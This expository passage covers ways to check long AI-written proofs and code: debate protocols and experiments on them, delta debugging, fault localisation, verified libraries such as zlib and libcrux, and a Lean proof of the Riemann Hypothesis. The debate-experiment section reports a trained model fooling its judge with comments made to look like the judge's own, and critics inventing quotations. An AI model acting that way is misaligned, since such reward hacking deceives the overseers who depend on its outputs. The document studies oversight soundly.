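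The judge could rule against any critic who can't name the bad step, but would then accept obfuscated arguments, and a judge who lets general doubt suffice would reject long sound ones. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a compromise in which the critic must supply something the verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample. The critic may also object that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to verify it within that budget. Allowing this objection puts the burden on the author, which seems reasonable for a proof, but a correct proof with too little explanation would fail.

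Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be relied on for two kinds of argument. The first kind is small enough that the debaters could find a single flaw by searching the whole argument. The second is robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Later theoretical work has developed a protocol for each.

### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

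*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debaters to be able to produce the whole argument, in steps that a person could judge. It models the argument as a computation that can consult human judgement. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must win with a probability above one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

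Their theorem for judgements that never vary says that if the computation takes T steps and S units of memory, there is a debate in which

- each honest debater does about T log T work,
- the judge does about S log T work, and
- the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is.

With T = 2²⁰ and S = 1,000, each debater needs about 21 million operations and the judge needs about 20,000, up to constant factors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the result to human judgements that vary at random and formalise the main theorem for that case in Lean.

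The sumcheck protocol and probabilistically checkable proofs can't do this job, because the general theorems behind them fail when a computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Competition between two debaters makes up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for such computations.

Obfuscation fails in doubly-efficient debate because the honest side can carry out every step itself and see where the opponent's version differs. The false argument about the 600-digit number would also have to list every division, and nobody could write that many lines.

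The drawback is that the honest side has to do at least as much work as the argument is long. A model may also reach a conclusion by a short route that no person could follow, while the version people can judge is too long to produce. For software, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Long machine-written proofs are a better fit because their steps are already written out, but the critic still has to judge each step correctly, and language models often can't.

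### Prover-estimator debate: doubt without a location

The 2025 protocol no longer asks the critic to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of them is to be true. It works like this:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet. She then names q smaller claims that would settle the matter.
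3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how their errors go together, as in the table above.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each smaller claim true or false. If the result for the main claim differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice bet on, she gains the difference, and otherwise she loses it.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues with that one.
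6. After d levels, a human judge checks the last claim and settles the final bet.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then picks a step and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the step is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain from the false argument is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, even though Bob never found the error.

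If all ten steps are true and Bob gives the same estimates, Alice gains 0.1 every time. Bob can't win by casting vague doubt on a sound argument, provided the rewards are the right size.

Those sizes depend on a number ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable. Overturning 2 of those 8 removes the majority. If someone picks the 2 at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. Each level of the debate carries ρ times the stakes of the level before, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late still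 recovers her earlier losses.

The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice answers truthfully, knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, and has a ρ-stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that holds her average reward to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

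Only the guarantee for a truthful Alice depends on her argument being stable. The protocol may reject an unstable argument even if it is right, but Alice still has no incentive to make a false one.

Bob's reply needs a circuit of size at most about q × 2³ᵠ × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and any part of the circuit may consult a copy of Alice. The factor q × 2³ᵠ is 128 for two smaller claims per level, 16,384 for four, and over ten billion for ten. Alice therefore has to arrange a hundred steps in several levels instead of presenting them all at once.

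The theorem also doesn't give us a usable Bob. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure can't be run. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so it gives debaters a reason to learn honesty but doesn't establish whether a particular proof is correct.

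An earlier version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, which broke the main result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors.

### Are long proofs stable?

Most proofs aren't usefully stable. If a conclusion needs all of its q smaller claims, one wrong claim defeats it. If the wrong claim is chosen at random, each claim has only a 1/q chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ equals q, its worst possible value.

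In the ten-step example, ρ is therefore 10. If the rules were set for ρ = 2, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/4, but Bob's evenly spread doubts would leave her with only 0.1.

The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, which is a severe problem for long proofs. The table applies this estimate to arguments with 2²⁰ basic steps.

| How the argument is built | Claims per level (q) | Levels (d) | ρ | Debates, roughly |
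|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim needs both of its parts | 2 | 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| Every claim needs all four of its parts | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Every claim has two separate proofs, with two parts each | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

For an ordinary proof, the number of debates equals the number of steps, however the levels are arranged. Each debate ends with a human judgement, so people might as well check every step.

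The last row is much better because a claim can be false only if both of its proofs contain an error. Mathematicians sometimes prove an important theorem in several ways, but rarely do this for every lemma. A language model could perhaps write a second proof of each lemma with little extra work. But the improvement depends on the two proofs failing for different reasons, and a model that misunderstands a definition may repeat the mistake in both.

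Even then, this saves human judgement, not computing. The margin η must be smaller than the honest reward 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so the factor 1/η² in the upper bound on Bob's circuit exceeds four trillion for the ordinary proof and four million for the one with duplicate proofs. A trained Bob might need much less computing than the bound allows, but nothing guarantees it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise that mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on single steps for prover-estimator debate to work. They suggest requiring a Lean proof for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. That division seems right, at least for proofs that someone can formalise.

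### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have run prover-estimator debate, or to have had current models debate long proofs designed so that neither side can find the flaw. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge with ordinary errors.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second copy of that model criticize the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a setup in which only the solver argued for its solution before the judge decided. They scored the judge by averaging its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

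| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory, since a critic that can't find the flaw can't help the judge much. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

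Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%.

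The critics were not reliably honest either. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critics invented quotations and accused the author of misreading the problem. In a separate test, the model learned to recognise wrong solutions when it was rewarded for correct verdicts, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. So a critic can recognise a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, even on problems much shorter than the proofs discussed here.

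This experiment also provides little evidence about locating errors, because the judge ruled only on the final answer. A wrong step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a judge who accepted the critic's objection might still have had to solve the problem. That would remove much of the benefit of examining one step.

Debate can help people as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Hearing a single model argue for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Each debater had only three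 turns of at most 100 words, which left little room for a long obfuscated argument.

Other researchers hide a known flaw and test whether a critic finds it. *Tampered ML* (2026) does this with designs for machine-learning research. To succeed, the critic must name the altered part of the design, say how it is wrong and give the right reason. A general suspicion doesn't count, so an expert who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument would score zero. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026), a study of cryptographic hardware, AI reviewers often missed flaws in the part of the design that verifies data. They also reported flaws in 3 of 24 reviews of clean code.

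### Formal proofs and their specifications

A fully formal proof avoids this problem because the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to guess where the flaw is. The dishonest debater who says that a 600-digit number has no factors in a certain range would have to prove it in Lean, and there is no such proof if the claim is false. Unless the kernel has a bug, making a formal proof longer or more confusing only makes it slower to check.

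The argument that the formal statement means what it should, by contrast, consists of many judgements, such as that each definition matches the usual one and that no condition is missing. If a statement depends on 20 definitions and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 82%. One wrong definition can make the theorem worthless, so this argument is as unstable as an ordinary proof.

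A mathematician may also suspect a misformalisation without being able to find it. If a model proves a famous conjecture in 200 lines, an expert might be almost certain that something is wrong with the statement, yet find every definition plausible. The author can reply that the expert has found no error. Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the proof is valid.

Formal tests can make such an argument more robust. Two teams could formalise the same theorem separately and use Lean to prove that their statements are equivalent. A wrong definition would then go unnoticed only if both teams made mistakes with the same effect, which is less likely if they didn't copy from each other or from the same faulty source.

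## How is a fault found in a long machine-written program?

Most programs have no specification that covers everything they should do, so a proof checker has nothing complete to check them against. Developers instead run the program on chosen inputs and judge the outputs. They decide whether an output is right using a test oracle, which can be a list of expected answers, a second program that does the same job, or a rule that every correct output obeys. A crash is also a useful sign of a fault, because almost no input should cause one.

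An oracle can be too lenient. If a test for a sorting program checks only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Those two rules are a complete description of correct sorting output, but nobody has written such rules for a whole web browser.

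A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes when the program runs. Many faults cause a failure only on some inputs, so a tester has to run the program on one of those inputs and notice that the result is wrong before the search for the fault can begin.

### Delta debugging

In 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had reduced to the essentials. They offered a signed T-shirt to any volunteer who simplified 20 of them. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with an algorithm called delta debugging. It needs a failing input and an automatic test, and works roughly like this:

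1. Cut the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one still causes the failure, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither does, cut the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test the input with one part left out at a time. Whenever a smaller input still fails, continue with that one.
3. Stop when removing any single piece makes the failure disappear.

Suppose an input has eight lines and line 7 alone causes the failure. The algorithm tests lines 1–4, 5–8, 5–6, 7–8 and finally 7, so it needs five tests. The search takes longer if lines 1, 7 and 8 cause the failure only in combination, an example from Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the same work:

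| Lines kept | Same failure? | What the algorithm does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 alone, or 5–8 alone | No | Cuts the input into quarters |
| Any one quarter alone | No | Leaves out one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | No | Puts lines 1 and 2 back |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | Yes | Drops lines 3 and 4 for good |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Drops lines 5 and 6 for good |
| 1, 7, 8 | Yes | Drops line 2 for good |
| Any two of 1, 7 and 8 | No | Stops |

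This takes 19 different tests, so delta debugging still works when causes interact, but more slowly. It needs at most n² + 3n tests for n pieces, and only about 2 log₂ n if a single piece causes the failure and every input containing it fails. Mozilla crashed when it printed a web page of 896 lines, for which these formulas give 805,504 and 20 tests. Delta debugging reduced the page to one line in 57 tests. It also cut the 95 recorded user actions to three, and the two searches together took 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

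The algorithm may not find the smallest input that fails. Suppose a calculator program crashes whenever it adds x and y, and the failing input is `(x+y)`. Removing any single character prevents the crash (removing one bracket, for example, causes a syntax error), so the algorithm stops at `(x+y)`, even though `x+y` also causes the crash.

The search can also switch from one fault to another. Zeller fed random characters to NROFF, an old text-formatting program, and counted any crash as the failure. The algorithm reduced the input from 1,000 characters to two or three. When the test accepted only crashes at the same place in the program, more than 50 characters remained, so the shorter input had triggered a different fault.

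Delta debugging reduces the input, but the developer still has to find the fault in the code. Zeller reduced a 755-character program that crashed the compiler GCC to 77 characters. He then applied the algorithm to GCC's 31 optimisation options and found two that each prevented the crash. These results gave GCC's developers useful clues but did not identify the faulty line. A short input helps mainly because it usually makes a program execute much less code, which leaves less to search.

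### Bisecting versions

If an older version of a program passes a test and the current one fails, developers can bisect the versions in between, as a referee bisects a disputed run of a program. With 1,024 versions, this takes ten tests. The version-control system Git has a command for this, `git bisect`.

The method assumes that every version runs and that the test gives a reliable result. Suppose a faulty version crashes in only half of its runs. If five of the ten versions tested are faulty, the search ends in the right place only if all five crash, which has about a 3% chance. Running each version up to seven times and marking it faulty if it crashes raises the chance to 96%.

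Bisection can also identify the wrong change when two changes interact. Suppose version 300 adds a function that mishandles negative numbers, and no code passes it a negative number until version 700. The test first fails at version 700, so bisection identifies that version, although the code added there may be correct.

A single version can also contain a very large change. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe an update to the GNU debugger that altered 178,000 lines. They split the update into 8,721 small changes and searched these with delta debugging. Most combinations didn't produce a working program, so the search needed 470 tests to find the one change responsible. At an average of 190 seconds per test, that is about 25 hours. Grouping the changes by the function each belonged to reduced the number of tests to 97. A developer who lets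 an AI system write code can avoid much of this work by having it save small changes that each leave the program working.

### A compiler written by sixteen AI agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler with no person actively directing them. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors.

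At first the agents worked from test suites with hundreds of separate tests, so each could pick a different failing one. The kernel was harder to divide because it either worked or didn't, so all the agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, which compiled the kernel correctly, as an oracle. A script gave most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, to GCC and the rest to Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files in Claude's share weren't the problem. If it failed, the script could move some of those files to GCC and try again. Each agent had a different random share, so they could work on different faults at the same time.

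Here is how such a search might go with eight files, if Claude's compiler mistranslates only file 6:

| Files compiled by Claude's compiler | Files compiled by GCC | Kernel works? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No |
| 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | No |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Yes |

Only file 6 remains, so the compiler mistranslates that file. The agent must still find the faulty rule in the compiler's 100,000 lines, but it can now compare the two compilers' output for one file instead of the whole kernel.

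Simple halving fails if two files cause trouble only together. Suppose code in file 2 passes a small number to code in file 7 through a register, a storage slot in the processor, and the number doesn't fill it. GCC's code always clears the unused part before passing a number and ignores it when receiving one. Code from Claude's compiler leaves junk there when passing a number and reads it as part of the number when receiving one, so the kernel fails only if Claude's compiler compiles both files. The kernel then works when that compiler handles only files 1–4 or only files 5–8. Carlini reports that the agents did meet such pairs and needed delta debugging to find them.

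The procedure requires a trusted program that does the same job and whose output can be mixed, piece by piece, with the new program's output. Developers rewriting an existing program often have one, but most new software has no counterpart.

The agents also needed quick tests, because they would otherwise spend hours running the full suite. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could tell when a test that used to pass had started to fail. Different agents got different samples. With 10% samples, the chance that at least one of the 16 agents runs a given test is about 81%.

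The finished compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one for GCC, but it still has considerable defects. To start Linux, an x86 computer needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version is over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, are still buggy, and the compiler fails to build some projects. Even with every optimisation turned on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

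### Ranking lines by test results

Another method compares the lines that failing tests run with those that passing tests run. Researchers call this spectrum-based fault localisation, where the spectrum is the record of which lines each test runs. For example, in a function that calculates a ticket price, adults pay 20, children under 12 pay 10, and members should get 5 off.

```
1  def price(age, member):
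2      p = 20
3      if age < 12:
4          p = 10
5      if member:
6          p = p + 5
7      return p
```

Line 6 adds 5 where it should subtract 5. A common way to score each line is the Ochiai formula, which comes from biology:

score = f / √(F × e)

Here f is the number of failing tests that execute the line, F is the number of all failing tests, and e is the number of all tests that execute the line. A score of 1 means that every failing test executes the line and no passing test does. With four tests, the prices for the two members are wrong:

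| Line | Adult guest | Child guest | Adult member | Child member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | 2/√(2 × 4) = 0.71 |
| 4 | – | Runs | – | Runs | 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50 |
| 6 | – | – | Runs | Runs | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1.00 |
| Test result | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | |

Line 6 comes first, as it should. Now suppose line 4 is also wrong and sets the child's price to 0. A child guest pays 0 instead of 10, so that test fails. A child member pays 0 + 5 = 5, which is the right price, so that test now passes. Two tests fail, as before, but the scores change:

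| Line | Failing tests that run it | All tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 4 (faulty) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 (faulty) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Both faulty lines now rank below every correct line, because the two mistakes cancel out in one test and cause separate failures in two others. Grouping the failing tests by likely cause and ranking the lines for each group can help, but with only a few tests it is hard to tell which failures share a cause.

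Even with one fault, the method can't distinguish between lines that always run together, such as lines 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the fault is a missing instruction, no line contains it, so the scores can at best point to nearby code.

### Locating faults with language models

A language model can look for a fault starting from a written bug report, without a failing test. Agentless, a system from a 2025 paper, has a model choose suspicious files, then functions within them, and then lines. In tests with GPT-4o on 300 bug reports from Python projects, its repairs touched the right file in about 70% of cases, the right function in about half, and the right lines in about 35%.

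LocAgent, another system from 2025, gives the model a graph of how a program's files and functions depend on one another. On largely the same reports, its first five suggestions included the right files about 93% of the time, and its first ten included the right functions about 77% of the time. Allowing several suggestions makes the task easier, so the two systems' figures aren't directly comparable. For both systems, accuracy fell as the required location became more precise.

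"Right" here means the places the developers changed to repair the fault. Developers can often repair a fault in more than one place, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable. Both systems used models from 2024, so current models probably do better.

Models can do more when they can run the program. In a 2026 experiment on a compression library, described below, Claude ran automatic tests and traced a crash to a single addition in the software underneath the library. One success doesn't show how often a model would manage this, but a crash that a model can reproduce is a much better starting point than a user's description.

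### When a program verifier reports a failure

Some languages let developers write the specification next to the code and have a program verifier try to prove that the two agree. Dafny is a language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs in Rust. Both translate the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an automatic solver. This Dafny program doubles a number by adding 2 repeatedly:

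```
1   method Double(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
2     ensures s == 2 * n
3   {
4     s := 0;
5     var i := 0;
6     while i < n
7     {
8       s := s + 2;
9       i := i + 1;
10    }
11  }
```

Line 2 is the specification. The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it with a message that it could not prove the condition on line 2. A loop can run any number of times, so the verifier doesn't follow it round by round. It knows only what the developer has stated as an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every round. This loop needs two, placed between lines 6 and 7:

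```
      invariant i <= n
      invariant s == 2 * i
```

When the loop ends, i is no longer below n, so the first invariant gives i = n and the second gives s = 2n. Dafny then accepts the program. Small changes produce other reports:

| Program | What Dafny can't prove | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|
| As printed, without invariants | The condition on line 2 | Nowhere, since only a hint is missing |
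| With both invariants, but line 8 adds 3 | That `s == 2 * i` still holds after each round | The code |
| With both invariants, but line 2 requires `2 * n + 1` | The condition on line 2 | The specification, if the aim was to double n |

A missing hint and a wrong specification produce the same error message here. Running the program helps tell them apart. For n = 1 it returns 2, which satisfies the original line 2 but violates the altered one. If a run violates the specification, either the code or the specification is wrong, and only someone who knows what the program is for can say which. If many runs satisfy it, a missing hint is more likely, though an untested input may still fail.

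In longer programs, developers narrow down the location of a failure by adding statements. An `assert` makes the verifier prove a condition at a chosen point, so a series of them shows where the proof first fails. An `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, much like `sorry` in Lean. If the rest of the program passes after an `assume`, the problem is in the assumed condition. The solver may also time out on a true condition, and adding more detailed assertions often helps.

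### Rare triggers and weak tests

Methods that start from a failing test are useless if no test fails. For instance, the four tests of the ticket function execute every line, and they all pass once line 6 is corrected. They would still pass if someone replaced `age < 12` with `age <= 12`, which would wrongly give a 12-year-old the child's price, because none of the tests involves a 12-year-old.

Mutation testing looks for gaps in a program's tests. A tool makes many small changes to the program, each in a separate copy, and runs the tests on every copy. If a changed copy passes them all, either the change doesn't affect the program's behavior or a test is missing. The method measures how well the tests catch the kinds of mistake the tool introduces, so it reveals little about other kinds.

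Running more random tests helps little if the fault's trigger is very rare. Suppose a program fails for only one of the 2³² values of a 32-bit number. A hundred million random tests would have only about a 2.3% chance of hitting it. If the trigger is one 64-bit value, random testing has almost no chance of finding it. An author who wants to hide a fault can choose such a trigger deliberately, so passing tests offer little protection against a malicious program.

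Accidental faults are usually easier to find than deliberately hidden ones because they tend to occur at extreme values, such as zero or the largest possible number. Fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of test inputs, therefore try extreme values early. Many also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and make variations of the inputs that reach new parts.

### Bugs around a verified compression library

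A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, but only for the code and the properties it concerns. The Lean version of the zlib compression library is a good test of this. One of its main theorems is that, for any file smaller than one gigabyte, compressing the file and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in 2026 to break the library with a Claude agent. The experimenter first removed the theorems and the documentation, so that Claude wouldn't see that the code had a correctness proof and give up.

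Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code nearly 106 million times. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against the original zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside what the proofs cover.

One fault is in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which has no theorems. Each archive records the size of its compressed contents, and the code reserves that much memory without checking the recorded size against the actual file size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashes the program. The theorem about returning the original file does not apply here, because it covers only data that the library itself has compressed.

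The other fault is in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. An attacker can sometimes use an overflow like this to take control of a program.

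Only the 24 largest values of n cause the overflow. 106 million attempts with randomly chosen values would have had about a one in seven billion chance of hitting any of them. An archive whose stated size is the largest 64-bit number triggers the fault immediately.

A long search found no faults in the parts of the program covered by proofs, which is good evidence for verification. Calling the whole program verified would be misleading, though, because a fault in the archive reader, which the proofs don't cover, can still crash a user's program. The proofs also help locate faults, since a developer who sees a crash can start with the parts without proofs.

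### The dispute over libcrux

A dispute over another library, libcrux, concerns whether the proofs themselves were in order. Libcrux is a collection of cryptographic programs in Rust from Cryspen, which advertises it as formally verified. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, published on 5 February 2026 by the rival firm Symbolic Software, reported several security faults in libcrux and related Cryspen software. Both companies sell security services, so neither is neutral.

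Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the parts it covers, and that the rest still needs review and testing. He acknowledges two recent bugs in libcrux and says both were in unverified code. One was his own mistake, in a fallback that the computers he tested on never used. He adds that libcrux is an early release, that not all of it is verified, and that each part's documentation states what Cryspen has proved. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

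Bhargavan also describes HACL\*, an older library he helped to build, which supplied some of libcrux's code. Its developers verified 245,000 lines in F\*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from them. In nine years of use, they twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. This supports his advice to look there first.

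The critics answered with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is their name for Cryspen). It reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One is in a formula that expands a shortened number x of d bits:

- The standard requires (3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.
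- Cryspen's specification had (3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.

For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The number 1664 is correct in the neighbouring formula for shortening numbers, so someone probably copied it from there. Symbolic Software says that the two versions disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists, but for d = 11 and x = 0 both give 0. The specification is still clearly wrong, and testing it on x = 0 with d = 1 would have exposed the mistake.

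Another error is in the specification of encryption, which omits a conversion step and so adds numbers in two incompatible formats. In both cases the critics found that the Rust code follows the standard and only the specification is wrong. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed at the mismatch, just as verification in Dafny fails when the specification doesn't match the code.

The remaining error is a false lemma, which states that certain 12-bit numbers, ranging from 0 to 4095, always fit into a single bit. According to the critics, F\* never rejected it because the build skips slow proofs by default and accepts their claims unchecked. They found no automated job that turns on the full check, although Cryspen's status page listed the module as fully verified.

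This conflicts with Bhargavan's account, in which Cryspen accepts a change to the code only after the code passes verification again. Anyone with access to the build files can check which proofs run, without relying on either company's word. Bhargavan wrote his reply before the critics published these three errors, so it doesn't address them. His statement about bugs in the verified code may still be true, since none of the three is a demonstrated fault in what the Rust code computes. But if the critics are right about the build, Cryspen was wrong to list that module as fully verified.

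Five days after Bhargavan's reply, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported two faults in the running code for digital signatures. An update added a wrong specification of some processor instructions, which the proofs take as an axiom. As with a false axiom in Lean, a proof that relies on it establishes nothing. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), the firm's founder, Kobeissi, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He reports that one of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi is a party to the dispute, but VulnCheck's security advisory, *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, separately lists several of the faults in running code as fixed.

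The translation from Rust to F\* is another possible source of error, because the proofs are about the translated program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the translator, hax, and describes ways the F\* version can differ from the Rust code that users run. Such a difference can remain even if the specification is right and F\* has checked every proof. Running the same tests on both versions and comparing the outputs could expose the difference, if one of the tests triggers it.

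## How far can AI-generated proofs and programs be trusted when nobody has read them?

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks and doesn't fully understand it himself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he published "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

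The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their distribution to the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that he was right, so even a faulty proof would reach a plausible conclusion. Confidence in this proof therefore has to come from checking it.

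### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code on his blog, Xena: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four. Sutherland (2026) logged most of the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release.

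The question about the statement was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained the statement, in a definition only a few lines long. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition avoids several mistakes that a careless author could have made. It writes the excluded zeros as `-2 * (n + 1)`, because with plain n the list would start at 0 instead of −2. The fraction 1/2 would be 0 in natural-number arithmetic, but here it is a real number because it is set equal to the real part of s. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns an value there by convention. The condition s ≠ 1 stops that convention from affecting the hypothesis.

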